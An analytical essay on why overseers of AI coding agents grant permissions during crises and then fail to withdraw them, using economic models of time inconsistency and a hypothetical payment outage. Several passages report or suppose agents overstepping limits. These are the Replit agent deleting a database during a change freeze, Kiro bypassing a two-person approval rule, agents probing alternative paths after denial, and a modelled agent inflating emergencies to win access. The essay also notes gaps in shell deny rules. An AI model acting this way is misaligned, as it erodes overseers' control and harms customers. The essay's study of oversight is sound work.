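# Time-inconsistent oversight: why AI agents gain permissions under pressure and keep them

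## Overseers, permissions and time inconsistency

Time-inconsistent oversight occurs when the overseer of an AI agent sets a sensible limit on what the agent may do, lifts it under pressure, and then finds it hard to restore. The overseer is whoever decides what the agent may do and can change that decision, whether a single engineer, a company or a government body. Repeated often enough, this pattern produces permission creep, in which an agent ends up with more authority than its overseer would have approved as a whole.

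A software outage shows how this can happen. Suppose engineers at an online payment company use a coding agent. The team's rule, written in a quiet week, lets the agent read the logs of the production systems (the live systems that customers use) but not change anything there, because a bad change can destroy customer records and an engineer who has just woken up is unlikely to check one well. At two in the morning, payments stop. The agent traces the fault to a database setting and proposes a correction on forty servers, which would take the engineer on call over an hour to make by hand. She gives the agent write access and payments resume ten minutes later, but the agent still has the access the next morning.

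The grant may have been the right decision, but the team had considered outages when it wrote the rule and had decided against making such a grant during one.

### How overseers set an agent's authority

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define AI agents as systems that combine a large language model with other software to call and execute external tools. In the outage, the tools are a command line and a database program. To access the production database, the agent also needs a credential, such as a password or a key. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish a system's affordances, the resources and opportunities through which it can affect the world, from its permissions, the authorisations to use them. For example, an agent may be able to open and read a social media site but lack permission to post.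 Stix and colleagues recommend the old security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only what its task requires. The engineer changed both affordances and permissions at once, by handing over a credential and lifting a ban.

People who deploy an agent choose how much it does between human checks. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 types of failure and found every type at both low and high autonomy. The form of the failure varied with autonomy, including how far the harm reached and whether anyone could undo it. The same model on the same task can fail differently under a different configuration, so the overseer's decisions deserve study apart from the quality of the model.

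Those decisions come in two basic kinds. A standing rule decides in advance whether the agent may take a class of actions, must ask first, or may never take them. A runtime approval settles one action when the agent asks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has both. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. An engineer who wants to let the agent past a broad deny rule for one night has to delete or rewrite that rule, and someone has to remember to restore it.

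Runtime approvals can also turn into standing rules. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the prompt typically offers "Yes", "No" and a version of "Yes, and don't ask again". For a shell command, that last answer writes an allow rule into a settings file, and the rule applies to future sessions in the same code repository. An approval to modify files lasts only until the session ends. The person answering usually wants to get on with the task, which makes it a bad time to set a rule for later sessions.

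The rules operate within whichever mode is active. The table follows the *permission modes* in Anthropic's documentation for the product and applies each one to the outage.

| Mode | Who decides | A write to production that no standing rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The engineer, for most edits, commands and network access | The engineer gets a prompt |
| acceptEdits | The engineer, except for file edits and simple file commands in the working folder | The engineer gets a prompt |
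| plan | The engineer, on a written plan | The agent proposes the change and waits |
| auto | A second AI model, the classifier | The classifier blocks it by default |
| dontAsk | Rules fixed in advance | Claude Code refuses it |
| bypassPermissions | Nobody, apart from a few fixed safeguards | It runs at once |

"Never" rules apply in all six modes, but a rule on shell commands matches only the command's wording, so it can miss the same program written another way. Withholding the credential is more reliable. A limit that the user only states in conversation is less reliable than either, because the classifier applies it but can lose it when the software condenses a long session.

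Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Its default block list includes production deployments, migrations and changes to shared infrastructure. A user can lift some of these blocks by sending a message that approves the action and names both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. The approval covers only that one action unless the user makes it standing. During the outage, the engineer could therefore approve this correction on these servers once, without granting a standing permission. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends permissions modelled on the Unix command sudo, which raises a user's privileges for a single task rather than permanently. It also finds that current agents offer only limited management of privileges.

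Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents tend either to interrupt the user with frequent prompts or to leave the review to an AI model that the user can barely inspect or control. Frequent prompts are a doubtful safeguard because people who face too many tend to grant too much. Users can instead decide before the work starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set one standing rule for each category of consequence before a simulated working day. The payment team also set a standing rule in advance, but kept it only until the first bad night.

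### Plans that their makers abandon

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz gave the classic account of why such plans fail. He imagined a person who chooses the best spending plan for the years ahead but remains free to reconsider it. This person generally won't follow the plan, even if everything turns out as he expected. The weight he gives to a future pleasure depends on how far off it is, so the weights shift as the dates approach and he comes to prefer a different plan. Only a person who discounts the future at a constant rate avoids the problem, because for him the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same whether he compares them in 1956 or in 1957.

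This is time inconsistency, in which a planner chooses the plan that seems best but no longer prefers it when the time comes to follow it, despite having learned nothing unforeseen. In the quiet week, an hour of lost payments and a small chance of ruined records were both remote, and the team judged the risk to the records to be worse. At two in the morning, the payments are being lost now, while the ruined records are still only a possibility. If the team gives the lost hour extra weight just because it is happening now, its ranking can reverse without any new information.

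The same result can arise without shortsightedness. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where, for society as a whole, it would be best that nobody built houses. If people believed that the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would not build there. But they know that once the houses stand, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do, so they build, and the government protects them. Each decision is the best one available at the time, yet the outcome is worse than if the government had been able to commit in advance to not protecting houses there. Kydland and Prescott state explicitly that myopia is not the cause, since their policymaker takes the whole future into account. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) adds that the problem does not require conflict between interest groups, since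 it arises even in a society of identical households.

The payment team can create its own version of the flood plain problem. Engineers who expect the agent to get write access whenever payments stop have little reason to write and rehearse a manual recovery procedure. When payments stop, the team then has no such procedure, and granting access is the best choice left. The team could therefore break its rule at every outage even if nobody is impatient or weak-willed.

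### Learning, negligence and unauthorised access

Three other things can look like time inconsistency from outside. The most respectable is learning, since an outage always brings new information, which may show that the rule was a bad one. The test is what the team would have written in the quiet week if somebody had described this outage to it in full. A plan can contain conditions, and Kydland and Prescott deal with uncertainty by letting each planned decision depend on what the decision-maker observes. If the team would have written "never, unless payments are down and the manual repair takes over an hour", the engineer carried out the team's own plan, and the team's only mistake was to leave the exception unwritten. If the team would still have written "never" given the same facts, the grant was time-inconsistent.

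Time inconsistency is a conflict between two judgements by the same overseer, and deciding which one to follow takes further argument. The test does not prove that the judgement made in the quiet week was right. People in a meeting room may underestimate the harm an outage does, and the engineer watching payments fail may be the better judge. Strotz thought it irrational to obey a plan merely because it had once been the best one.

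Negligence is easier to distinguish from time inconsistency in principle than in the records. An engineer who approves a command without reading it, or forgets to delete a credential, has not reversed a judgement, because she never made one. Time inconsistency can occur without any carelessness. An old permission in a settings file is ambiguous evidence, because somebody may have considered removing it and decided against it, or may have forgotten it. Approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many requests, is closer to negligence, although the design of the approval prompts causes much of it.

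Lastly, an agent may take authority that nobody gave it. Wang and colleagues recount how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database in July 2025, during a freeze on all changes that no overseer had relaxed. They also describe a more mixed case, in which Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a bug. Kiro, which had inherited the elevated access of one of the engineers, bypassed a rule that two people must approve any change to production. It took down a cloud service in mainland China for about thirteen hours. People could have arranged the inherited access differently, but stricter habits in granting access would not by themselves have prevented the bypass.

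### Formal and practical power to withdraw

In terms of access control alone, the engineer's grant is almost perfectly reversible. When a user removes a rule in Claude Code, the change applies from the agent's next tool call, and disabling a credential can take seconds.

Going back to work under the old rule is harder. Suppose the agent has handled every outage for half a year. The manual recovery procedure now describes servers that no longer exist, the night rota has shrunk from two engineers to one, and sales has promised customers recovery within fifteen minutes. The engineers are also out of practice. According to earlier automation research cited by Wang and colleagues, the better a system performs, the less prepared people are when they eventually have to take over. Undoing all this may take months, though that estimate is a judgement about how slowly staffing, procedures and expectations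 change, not a measurement.

An overseer has formal power to withdraw a permission when it has the right and the technical means to do so. It has practical power when it can withdraw the permission and carry on working, with losses it would actually accept. The difference between the two is the burden of reinstating the rule. Before the permission is granted, the rule is worth keeping if the harm it prevents outweighs the output lost. Afterwards, restoring it is worthwhile only if that net benefit also exceeds the burden of reinstatement. A rule with a modest net benefit can therefore be worth keeping but not worth restoring once somebody has lifted it. An engineer who plans to remove the access in the morning is assuming that reinstatement will be no burden, which is nearly true on the first morning.

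Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply a similar distinction to whole societies. They argue that delegating to AI does not in itself disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The payment team has kept its decision rights but risks losing its replacement option, a fallback that would let it do the work without the agent's extra permission.

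Research on agents has given little attention to withdrawing permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state between tasks, found that only 72 of 435 works address authority. Those works include ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them dynamically or let them expire. Michael and Roesner report that commercial agents do let users change their policies over time, so products allow manual revocation even where academic designs overlook it. Manual revocation protects only the formal power to withdraw a permission, because somebody must remember to use it.

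Withdrawing permissions also has limits. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not work against agents that act at superhuman speed and scale, and that overriding an agent may be impossible once it has taken an irreversible action. It also notes that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the benefit of having an agent that works on its own. The payment team's reason to keep the permission is the fifteen-minute recoveries, which it would lose by withdrawing it.

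### High-stakes pressure

An overseer is under high-stakes pressure when a permission decision is urgent, refusal would bring large and visible losses, and the harms of granting are delayed, uncertain or borne by other people. The night-time outage meets all three conditions. The engineer can see on a screen that failed payments are mounting by the minute. Corrupted records might surface weeks later, when the accounts fail to balance, and customers would be the first to suffer.

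Stix and colleagues use a related term, "high-stakes deployment context", for settings where a malfunction could have severe effects and where complexity and limited time to respond could let it cascade. Their term describes where an agent works, whereas pressure describes the position of the person deciding. An agent in a power station on an uneventful afternoon is in a high-stakes context, but its overseer is under no pressure. The two often coincide, and the features of the task then support opposite decisions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list criticality and reversibility among the properties that should govern how people delegate, and hold that irreversible acts such as deleting a database call for stricter limits. In the outage, the overseer has reason to let the agent act immediately because the task is critical, but also reason to keep it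 out because its actions could be irreversible.

The harm falls on others in other cases too. Some of the high-autonomy incidents that Wang and colleagues collected harmed people who had never used the agent. The customers whom Kiro cut off had no dealings with it. An overseer who would suffer such harm personally and immediately would have a strong reason to weigh it properly, even at two in the morning.

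Pressure can also build without an alarm. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic incentives to use AI systems in more complex and dangerous settings and give them broader permissions there. A firm that watches a competitor move faster with a less restricted agent can see how its own caution slows it down, while the harm that caution prevents remains hypothetical. Whether the decision to broaden permissions is also urgent depends on how quickly the firm believes it is falling behind.

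## Why an overseer grants in a crisis what it ruled out beforehand

The payment team may have abandoned its rule because of a bias towards the present, or because everyone expected the grant and nobody had prepared to work without it. The two models below, built on published economics, illustrate these explanations with hypothetical numbers. They can show how a reversal comes about and what it depends on, but not how often it happens.

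No published model appears to cover an overseer who wants to relax its own rule for an AI agent. The nearest formal work, *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), analyses commitment between an agent and the party it works for. In its model, the agent may gain by inflating its reports, but the overseer fixes its policy before the agent reports, so the model does not cover an overseer who later rewrites that policy. Schrage's MIT working paper, *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, is closer in subject. In his example, a finance chief tells an agent to flag any supplier renewal above 5 per cent, then at 11pm tells it to push one through anyway. Schrage writes that he borrows the vocabulary of game theory without its mathematics. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, finds that none of the work it covers on enforcing permissions studies a policy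 author who grants too much under time pressure because a narrower grant takes more effort.

### A bias towards the present

*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) uses a simple formula to model people who favour the present. An outcome in the current period counts in full, and an outcome t periods away counts for β × δ^t of its value. The discount factor δ represents ordinary patience. The present-bias factor β reduces the value of every future outcome by the same proportion, however far away it is. When a person compares outcomes at two future dates, β applies to both and cancels out. Once the nearer date arrives, β applies only to the later outcome, so the person's preference can flip, which is the reversal Strotz described.

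Let δ be 0.95 and β be 0.7. Suppose that giving the agent write access yields a benefit B during the crisis and then an expected harm of 1 in every later period, which is the average cost of the bad changes that an agent with standing access will sometimes make. If nobody ever withdraws the access, the later harm adds up to

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 19.

In the quiet week, the outage and its aftermath are both in the future, so the bias cancels out and the team compares B with the full harm of 19. During the outage, B is immediate but the harm is still to come, so the engineer weighs the harm at only 0.7 × 19 = 13.3. If B is between 13.3 and 19, the team's plan rules out the grant but the engineer makes it anyway, even though she has learned nothing that the plan left out. If B is 16, for example, the grant feels to her like a gain of 2.7, but it is a loss of 3 by the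 team's quiet-week accounting.

The reversal does not depend on these particular figures. With a present-bias factor of 0.7, it occurs whenever the benefit is worth between 70 and 100 per cent of the later harm. The duration of the grant matters much more. If the harm lasted a single period, it would amount to 0.95, the engineer would weigh it at 0.665, and her mistake could cause a net loss of at most 0.285. With a permanent grant, the maximum net loss is 5.7.

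Whether a company has a present bias is less clear. Economists usually apply the idea to experiences rather than money, since anyone who can borrow or save can move money between dates. An hour of lost revenue is money, so a solvent company has no special reason to overweight it. But the idea can apply to the engineer, because that night she experiences the alarms, the messages from managers and the relief when payments resume.

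Her shift schedule could have the same effect even if she isn't impatient. The economists Phelps and Pollak devised the formula to describe how one generation weighs its own consumption against that of its descendants, and Laibson adapted it to conflicts within one person. An engineer who hands over to a colleague at eight in the morning is a little like one of those generations, because she gets the benefit of granting the permission while somebody else bears most of the harm.

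In Laibson's model of saving, consumers protect themselves from overspending by holding assets whose sale they must start one period before they can spend the proceeds. He suggested that financial innovation, by making savings easier to reach, may have removed this protection and left people worse off. Similarly, a prompt that lets an overseer grant access with one keystroke makes authority easier to obtain. But requiring a delay would not work well in an emergency, because access that arrives one period late is mostly useless.

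### Putting off the return to the old rule

Now let the overseer restore the restriction after the crisis by paying a one-off cost of 10, and suppose the harm stops as soon as it does. In the first quiet period, it faces these total costs:

| Choice | Without bias | As a biased overseer feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore now | 10 | 10 |
| Restore next period | 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5 | 1 + 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 = 7.65 |
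| Never restore | 1 + 19 = 20 | 1 + 13.3 = 14.3 |

An unbiased overseer restores the rule at once. A biased one also prefers restoring it now to never restoring it, but would rather wait until the next period.

What the overseer does then depends on whether it expects its bias to last. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) distinguishes naive people, who expect to be free of their bias in future, from sophisticated people, who know that they will still have it. A naive overseer puts the job off, confident that it will do it next period. But the same table applies next period, and the overseer again compares 10 with 7.65. It always intends to restore the rule but never does, so it bears a harm of 20 to avoid a burden of 10. Wang and colleagues describe incidents that look similar from the outside, in which a grant outlasted its original conditions although the user had not granted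 it again, but forgetfulness would produce the same pattern.

Waiting looks better to a naive overseer whenever 1 + 9.5β is less than 10, which holds for any β below about 0.947. Marking down the future by only 6 per cent is therefore enough to make it put the job off for ever. With β at 0.7, a naive overseer restores promptly only if the burden of doing so is below about 3, whereas an unbiased one would accept any burden up to 20.

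A self-aware overseer cannot assume that it will act next period, so it must work out how long a delay it would accept. Waiting n periods means a harm of 1 now, further harm each period until the restoration, and then a loss of 10 from the restoration itself. Future losses are multiplied by 0.7, and by a further 0.95 for each period ahead, so the total is 14.3 − 7 × 0.95^n. This is 9.89 for a delay of nine periods and 10.11 for ten, compared with 10 for acting now. The overseer therefore never waits longer than nine periods, and it acts at once if it foresees that waiting would mean a longer delay.

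This reasoning follows O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000). *Choice and Procrastination* studies a task with a one-off cost and a lasting benefit that starts one period after the task. With that timing, the naive overseer compares 7.32 with 10 and still never acts, while the self-aware one waits at most twelve periods.

Their more troubling result is that even people who are nearly self-aware can put a task off forever. Suppose the overseer's true β is 0.70 but it expects its future β to be 0.71. It calculates that its future self would tolerate a delay of at most eight periods. So if it waits now, it expects to restore the rule within nine periods, a delay it can just tolerate. It waits, and because it reasons the same way every period, it never restores the rule. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that endless delay is an artefact of a simple model, because deadlines intervene and people may eventually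 learn that their plans are futile. But they doubt that people learn this quickly or apply the lesson to other situations.

Having a better option can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose the team could delete the agent's credential this afternoon but would prefer to redesign all its access controls. In *Choice and Procrastination*, a person picks which task to plan for by its long-run value, but whether she ever does it depends on how the immediate effort compares with the harm from a short delay. The team may therefore plan the redesign, keep postponing it, and never delete the credential, which it would have done if nobody had thought of the redesign. By the same logic, people may procrastinate more over important goals than minor ones, so high stakes don't guarantee that somebody will restore the rule.

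A naive overseer also grants access for much smaller benefits during the crisis, because it expects to restore the rule next period and so feels a cost of 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 = 6.65 instead of 13.3. It would have approved some of these grants in the quiet week as well. If the team expects a prompt return then, it puts the later cost at 9.5 and approves access for any benefit above that. The true cost is 19, because the return never happens. For benefits between 9.5 and 19, the plan and the crisis decision therefore agree, but both depend on the false expectation that the rule will be restored promptly. A self-aware overseer's true cost is at most 13.0, even if it takes the full nine periods to act.

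Self-awareness helps with restoring a rule, where the burden is immediate, but can do harm when granting access, where the reward is immediate. *Doing It Now or Later* gives the example of a person who has one cinema coupon to use on one of four successive Saturdays, when the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him. With β at one half, a naive person waits until the third week and takes the 8. A self-aware person foresees that he would give in during the third week, and therefore also during the second, so he takes the 3 in the first. A team that allows itself one emergency exception a quarter could use it too early for the same reason. An engineer who expects a colleague to use the exception on something trivial next week has little reason to save it for a serious outage.

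Strotz saw two reasonable responses for people who foresee such a conflict. They can bind their future selves by removing or penalizing options, or they can allow for their own disobedience and choose a plan they will actually follow. For the payment team, the second would mean writing a weaker rule that it could keep at two in the morning. A standing rule of "ask" does neither, because it leaves the decision until the bias is at work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports that most participants chose "ask" for most of their rules, and concludes that permission is partly "a commitment-design problem".

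### A grant that everyone expects

The second model follows Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example and contains no bias. A security office replaces the government, and a product team replaces the people who build houses. The team first decides whether to build and test a fallback, at a cost of 2. If a crisis then occurs, which has probability 0.3, the office decides whether to give the agent write access. Refusing costs 3 if the team has a fallback and 20 if it does not. Granting costs 12 either way, but the team bears only 1 of that, while customers and the rest of the company bear the other 11. The team bears the whole cost of its fallback and of any refusal.

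| Team's preparation | Office's decision in a crisis | Expected total cost | Part the team bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Refuse | 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Fallback | Grant | 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5.6 | 2.3 |
| No fallback | Refuse | 0.3 × 20 = 6.0 | 6.0 |
| No fallback | Grant | 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 | 0.3 |

Suppose the office decides each case on its merits. If the team has no fallback, the office grants access, because granting leads to a loss of 12 and refusing to a loss of 20. The team can predict this, so it expects to bear a loss of 0.3 without a fallback. With one, refusing would reduce the loss to 3, so the office would refuse and the team would expect to bear 2.9. The team therefore doesn't build a fallback, the office grants access in every crisis, and the expected total loss is 3.6. If the office could bind itself to refuse, the team would expect to bear 6.0 without a fallback and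 2.9 with one, so it would build the fallback and the expected total loss would fall to 2.9.

Kydland and Prescott remark that a policymaker who acts like this is hard to fault. A review that covers only what happened after the alarm went off will find each time that granting access was right, because the mistake was made months earlier, when the team decided it could do without a fallback. Kydland and Prescott also show that deciding case by case is harmless only if people's earlier choices don't depend on the policy they expect, or if those choices don't affect the outcome, and neither condition holds here.

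Plain selfishness on the team's part doesn't fully explain this, because Stokey's point about identical households also holds for identical teams. Suppose a company has twelve teams and the harm from any grant spreads evenly over all of them. Each team then bears 1 of the 12 units of harm from its own grant, as in the table, and 1 from each of the others' grants. Each expects to lose 12 × 0.3 × 1 = 3.6 when the office decides case by case, but 2.9 under a binding refusal. All twelve would vote for the binding rule, yet without it none would build a fallback, because a team that did so alone would lose 2.9 protecting itself and still bear 3.3 from the others' grants.

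A team will build its fallback if it thinks the chance that the office will refuse is above about 46 per cent, the point at which 0.3 × (20r + 1 − r) reaches 2.9, where r is that chance. The office has trouble being believed, because refusing an unprepared team would lose it 8 more that night than giving in. Teams will also look at what it did last time. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* makes this point about floods, saying that the public has studied past bailouts and may not believe that this time will be different. Each grant that other teams see therefore makes the next one more likely, even if nobody's preferences change.

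Kydland and Prescott note that people build on the flood plain "in the absence of a law" against it, and the company could avoid its own problem with a rule that every team must have a fallback. Once a team has one, refusing leads to the smaller loss on the night, so the office needs no special resolve. Somebody would have to check that the fallback works, because a team could write up a recovery procedure that doesn't work for less than 2, and the office would still face a loss of 20.

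The missing fallback can also compound the effect of present bias in the first model. It raises the benefit of granting access, which makes that benefit more likely to exceed 13.3, the threshold for a biased overseer. If the benefit exceeds 19, even an unbiased overseer will grant access. An engineer who grants it at that point is not giving in to present bias, though present bias may have contributed to the team's earlier failure to prepare a fallback.

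### Telling learning from temptation

The economist Fischer (1988) recalls that before 1977, the general argument for rules seemed to have a flaw. A policymaker with discretion could always adopt a desirable policy, so discretion seemed at least as good as any rule. The two models show that this argument for discretion can fail, because it assumes that the policymaker's judgement is sound at the moment of decision and that nobody has acted beforehand on a guess about that judgement. Where both assumptions hold, the argument still holds, most clearly in a crisis that brings real information.

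In the present-bias model, an overseer approves a permanent grant if its benefit is above a threshold, which is 19 without bias and 13.3 with bias. If an outage is unexpectedly severe and the benefit is 25, both kinds of overseer grant access. If the benefit is 10, both refuse. They differ only when the benefit falls between the two thresholds, so an investigator cannot identify bias from a record of grants alone and would also need an estimate of each grant's benefit.

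The team can apply the quiet-week test after the event by asking the next morning whether the agent should get the same access if an identical outage happened next month. The benefit and the harm would then both be in the future, so the bias cancels out. If the answer is yes, the team should rewrite the rule, and if it is no, the engineer gave in to temptation. The team has to assume the same manual procedure and staffing as before the outage. Otherwise, people may say yes only because they can no longer manage without the agent.

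This test does not detect the problem in the fallback model, where the office would correctly answer yes every time because the team has no fallback. The office has to ask instead whether the company would be better off if every team had known the answer in advance. In the example, the company would be worse off (3.6 against 2.9).

Answering "no" does not settle whose judgement the team should follow. Schrage argues that a person's advance instructions get their authority from the conditions under which she wrote them, including deliberation, distance from temptation and a willingness to be judged by later outcomes. Later outcomes count against the quiet-week rule as often as they support it. If repeated outages show that the rule was too strict, the team's calm when writing it gives it little authority.

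### When refusal is the worse mistake

The present-bias model also provides a strong argument for discretion. A biased overseer who knowingly grants permanent access can lose at most 5.7, the difference between 19 and 13.3. An overseer bound never to grant can lose any amount, because there is no limit to how bad a crisis may be. Suppose an ordinary crisis makes the grant worth 16 and a severe one makes it worth 40. The biased overseer grants in both and loses 3 in each ordinary crisis, while an absolute ban loses 21 in each severe one. Discretion therefore loses less on average if more than one crisis in eight is severe. If the overseer is also naive about restoring the rule, it will grant whenever the benefit exceeds 6.65, and can lose up to 12.35. This weakens the argument for discretion but does not overturn it, because the loss is still limited.

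The case for discretion is also stronger when crises are rare. If p is the probability of a crisis, the expected loss is 2 + 3p from building the fallback and refusing, and 12p from building nothing and granting. The fallback is therefore worth building only if p is above two ninths, or about 22 per cent. Below that, making teams prepare would be wasteful, and a binding refusal would only punish them for being unlucky. The St. Louis Fed gives the example of a river that seldom floods. When it does, policymakers with discretion can help the victims, which a strict rule against bailouts would prevent.

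A small share of catastrophic crises can also overturn the case for a binding refusal. Suppose the fallback fails in these crises, so that refusing causes a loss of 200 instead of 3. Each percentage point of such crises adds 0.3 × 0.01 × 197, or about 0.59, to the expected loss from refusing. The binding rule's advantage was only 0.7, so it becomes the worse choice once catastrophes make up more than about 1.2 per cent of crises, or one in 84. No overseer can estimate a probability that small with much confidence. In the present-bias model, a catastrophe produces no conflict, because the benefit of granting is far above 19 and the overseer would already have planned to grant.

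The office could be held to its earlier refusal except in catastrophes. That exception has to depend on the kind of crisis rather than the size of the loss, because the loss is partly the team's own doing. A team without a fallback can suffer a large loss even in an ordinary outage, and if that is enough to get it access, it has no reason to build a fallback. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks for AI systems, and suggests research on limiting the power to commit as well as on building trust.

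### Agents that learn what works

In both models, crises occur by chance, but an agent that requests access may influence how often its overseer believes there is one. Suppose that real crises still occur with probability 0.3, and that the agent also presents ordinary delays as emergencies with probability 0.2. If the security office cannot tell them apart and grants every request, the expected cost rises from 3.6 to 0.5 × 12 = 6.0. Only 60 per cent of alarms are then real, so refusing an unprepared team has an expected cost of 0.6 × 20 = 12 per alarm, the same as granting. The agent could therefore raise this many false alarms before the office would do better to refuse every request. Where the team has a fallback and the office refuses, false alarms gain the agent nothing and the total expected cost stays at 2.9.

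This argument is about incentives, and the models offer no evidence that deployed agents have learned to exaggerate. But some of the conditions it requires already exist. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a permission request is denied. Participants also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The study warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than people's preferences, which matters for permission systems that use past decisions to predict future ones. If such a system learned from the payment team's decisions during outages, it would grant access for any benefit above 13.3, even in quiet weeks, when the team would require 19.

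An overseer can try to catch an exaggerating agent by comparing its claims with what happened, but this can be slow. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* shows that the number of observations needed grows at least with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so catching an exaggeration half as large takes about four times as many. A team with five or six outages a year would need a long time to notice an agent that exaggerated only a little.

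## Why permissions granted in a crisis stay in force

In the present-bias model, restoring the rule carried a burden of 10 no matter when the overseer did it, and only a biased overseer put it off. But the burden can also grow while the permission lasts. Suppose it starts at 5 and rises by 2 in every period that the team works with the extra access. Restoring the rule avoids a harm of 1 now and 19 later, so it is worth a burden of up to 20. After eight periods the burden is 21, and even an unbiased overseer will leave the access in place.

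A far-sighted overseer would count the growing burden before granting access, and might still grant it. Problems arise when the person deciding at two in the morning assumes the burden will stay at 5, or when other people will bear it.

### Skill that fades while the agent does the work

One reason for the growth is that people forget how to do work they no longer do. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who faces many similar tasks, does some alone and hands the rest to an AI. At any moment, the person has a skill, θ, between 0 and 1, which determines how well they work unaided, and a delegation level, p, which is the share of tasks they give to the AI. The AI's skill, a, is fixed. The loss on a task is the squared gap between perfect skill and the skill of whoever does it, which is (1 − θ)² for the person and (1 − a)² for the AI.

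Skill changes at the rate

θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ].

The first term in the square brackets is learning, which increases with the share of work the person does alone and with the room left for improvement. The second is forgetting, which increases with the share they delegate, and Δ sets its strength. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows every change near either end, so someone who has forgotten almost everything relearns slowly.

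Delegation changes at the rate

κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²].

In this model, the person shifts work towards whoever currently does it better, at a speed that depends on κ. The AI's share of the work therefore rises while the AI does better work than the person and falls while it does worse. This happens even though nobody in the model is impatient or careless.

If a person always delegates the same share p of the work, their skill settles at (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δp), wherever it began. With Δ at 2, for example, someone who delegates 30 per cent ends up with a skill of 0.54. Once delegation responds to results, the two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and full delegation with no skill.

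There is a balance point between these outcomes, where the person is exactly as good as the AI and learning just offsets forgetting. With Huang and Vishnoi's default values (a = 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2), the person there has a skill of 0.5 and delegates a third of the work. The balance is unstable. A rising curve through this point marks the limit on delegation at each skill level. People who delegate more than the limit drift towards full delegation, and people who delegate less drift towards full skill. Based on the curve's slope at the balance point, the limit is about 43 per cent at a skill of 0.6 and about 24 per cent at a skill of 0.4.

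A more capable AI lowers this limit at every level of skill. The person has to outperform a better AI before delegation starts to fall, and gets less practice in the meantime. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the balance point moves to a skill of 0.8 and only 11 per cent delegation. Someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates a fifth of the work is within the limit with the weaker AI but over it with the stronger one.

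The stronger AI also makes the damage harder to notice. Huang and Vishnoi compare a person who begins with less skill than the AI with an identical person who has no AI. The AI may improve results at first, but they prove that the person who uses it starts doing worse no later than when the unaided person catches up with the AI. Starting from a skill of 0.4, the unaided person takes 0.74 units of the model's time to match an AI with a skill of 0.5, and 5.1 units to match one with a skill of 0.8. The maximum time that delegation can seem to help is therefore about seven times as long with the stronger AI.

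These results come from a mathematical model, which Huang and Vishnoi present as a guide to qualitative patterns. They use only synthetic data to illustrate how to estimate its parameters. They find the same two-outcome pattern in several variants of the model. In one variant, the person also learns by studying the AI's work, so they keep some skill even under full delegation. If the pull towards the AI's skill level is as strong as the forgetting, the person keeps half the AI's skill. A payment team that reviewed each of the agent's repairs the next morning would have some protection against losing its skills.

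### Whether one crisis is enough

The model describes a learner, so applying it to an overseer is an inference. For the payment team, the relevant skill is repairing the system by hand, which it will need to do if it takes away the agent's access. Suppose the team's skill is 0.6, the agent's is 0.5, and the team delegates 30 per cent of repairs. That is below the limit of 43 per cent at that skill level, so the team is safe.

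If the team hands over every repair during an emergency, its skill falls to 0.46 after about 0.54 units of time. At that level the limit is slightly below 30 per cent, so going back to the old share of delegation no longer stops its skill from falling. A team working entirely alone needs about 0.9 units to improve from 0.5 to 0.6. If that takes a year of practice, the complete handover has to last about seven months to push the team across the boundary, so a one-night emergency is far too short to do it.

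A single night could still lead to lasting delegation through habit. If the team returns to normal after the outage but now delegates 45 per cent of repairs, it is already over the limit, even though it has not yet lost any skill. The team is still better than the agent, so it gradually takes work back. But it loses skill faster than it takes back work, and once it is less skilled than the agent, it starts to delegate more again. The team's actions in the weeks after a crisis therefore matter more than its actions during the crisis.

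The model assumes a steady flow of similar tasks, each of which teaches something. That assumption fits an outage team badly, because a team with five or six serious outages a year gets little practice even without an agent. Such a team may have little skill to lose, or may keep its skill through drills.

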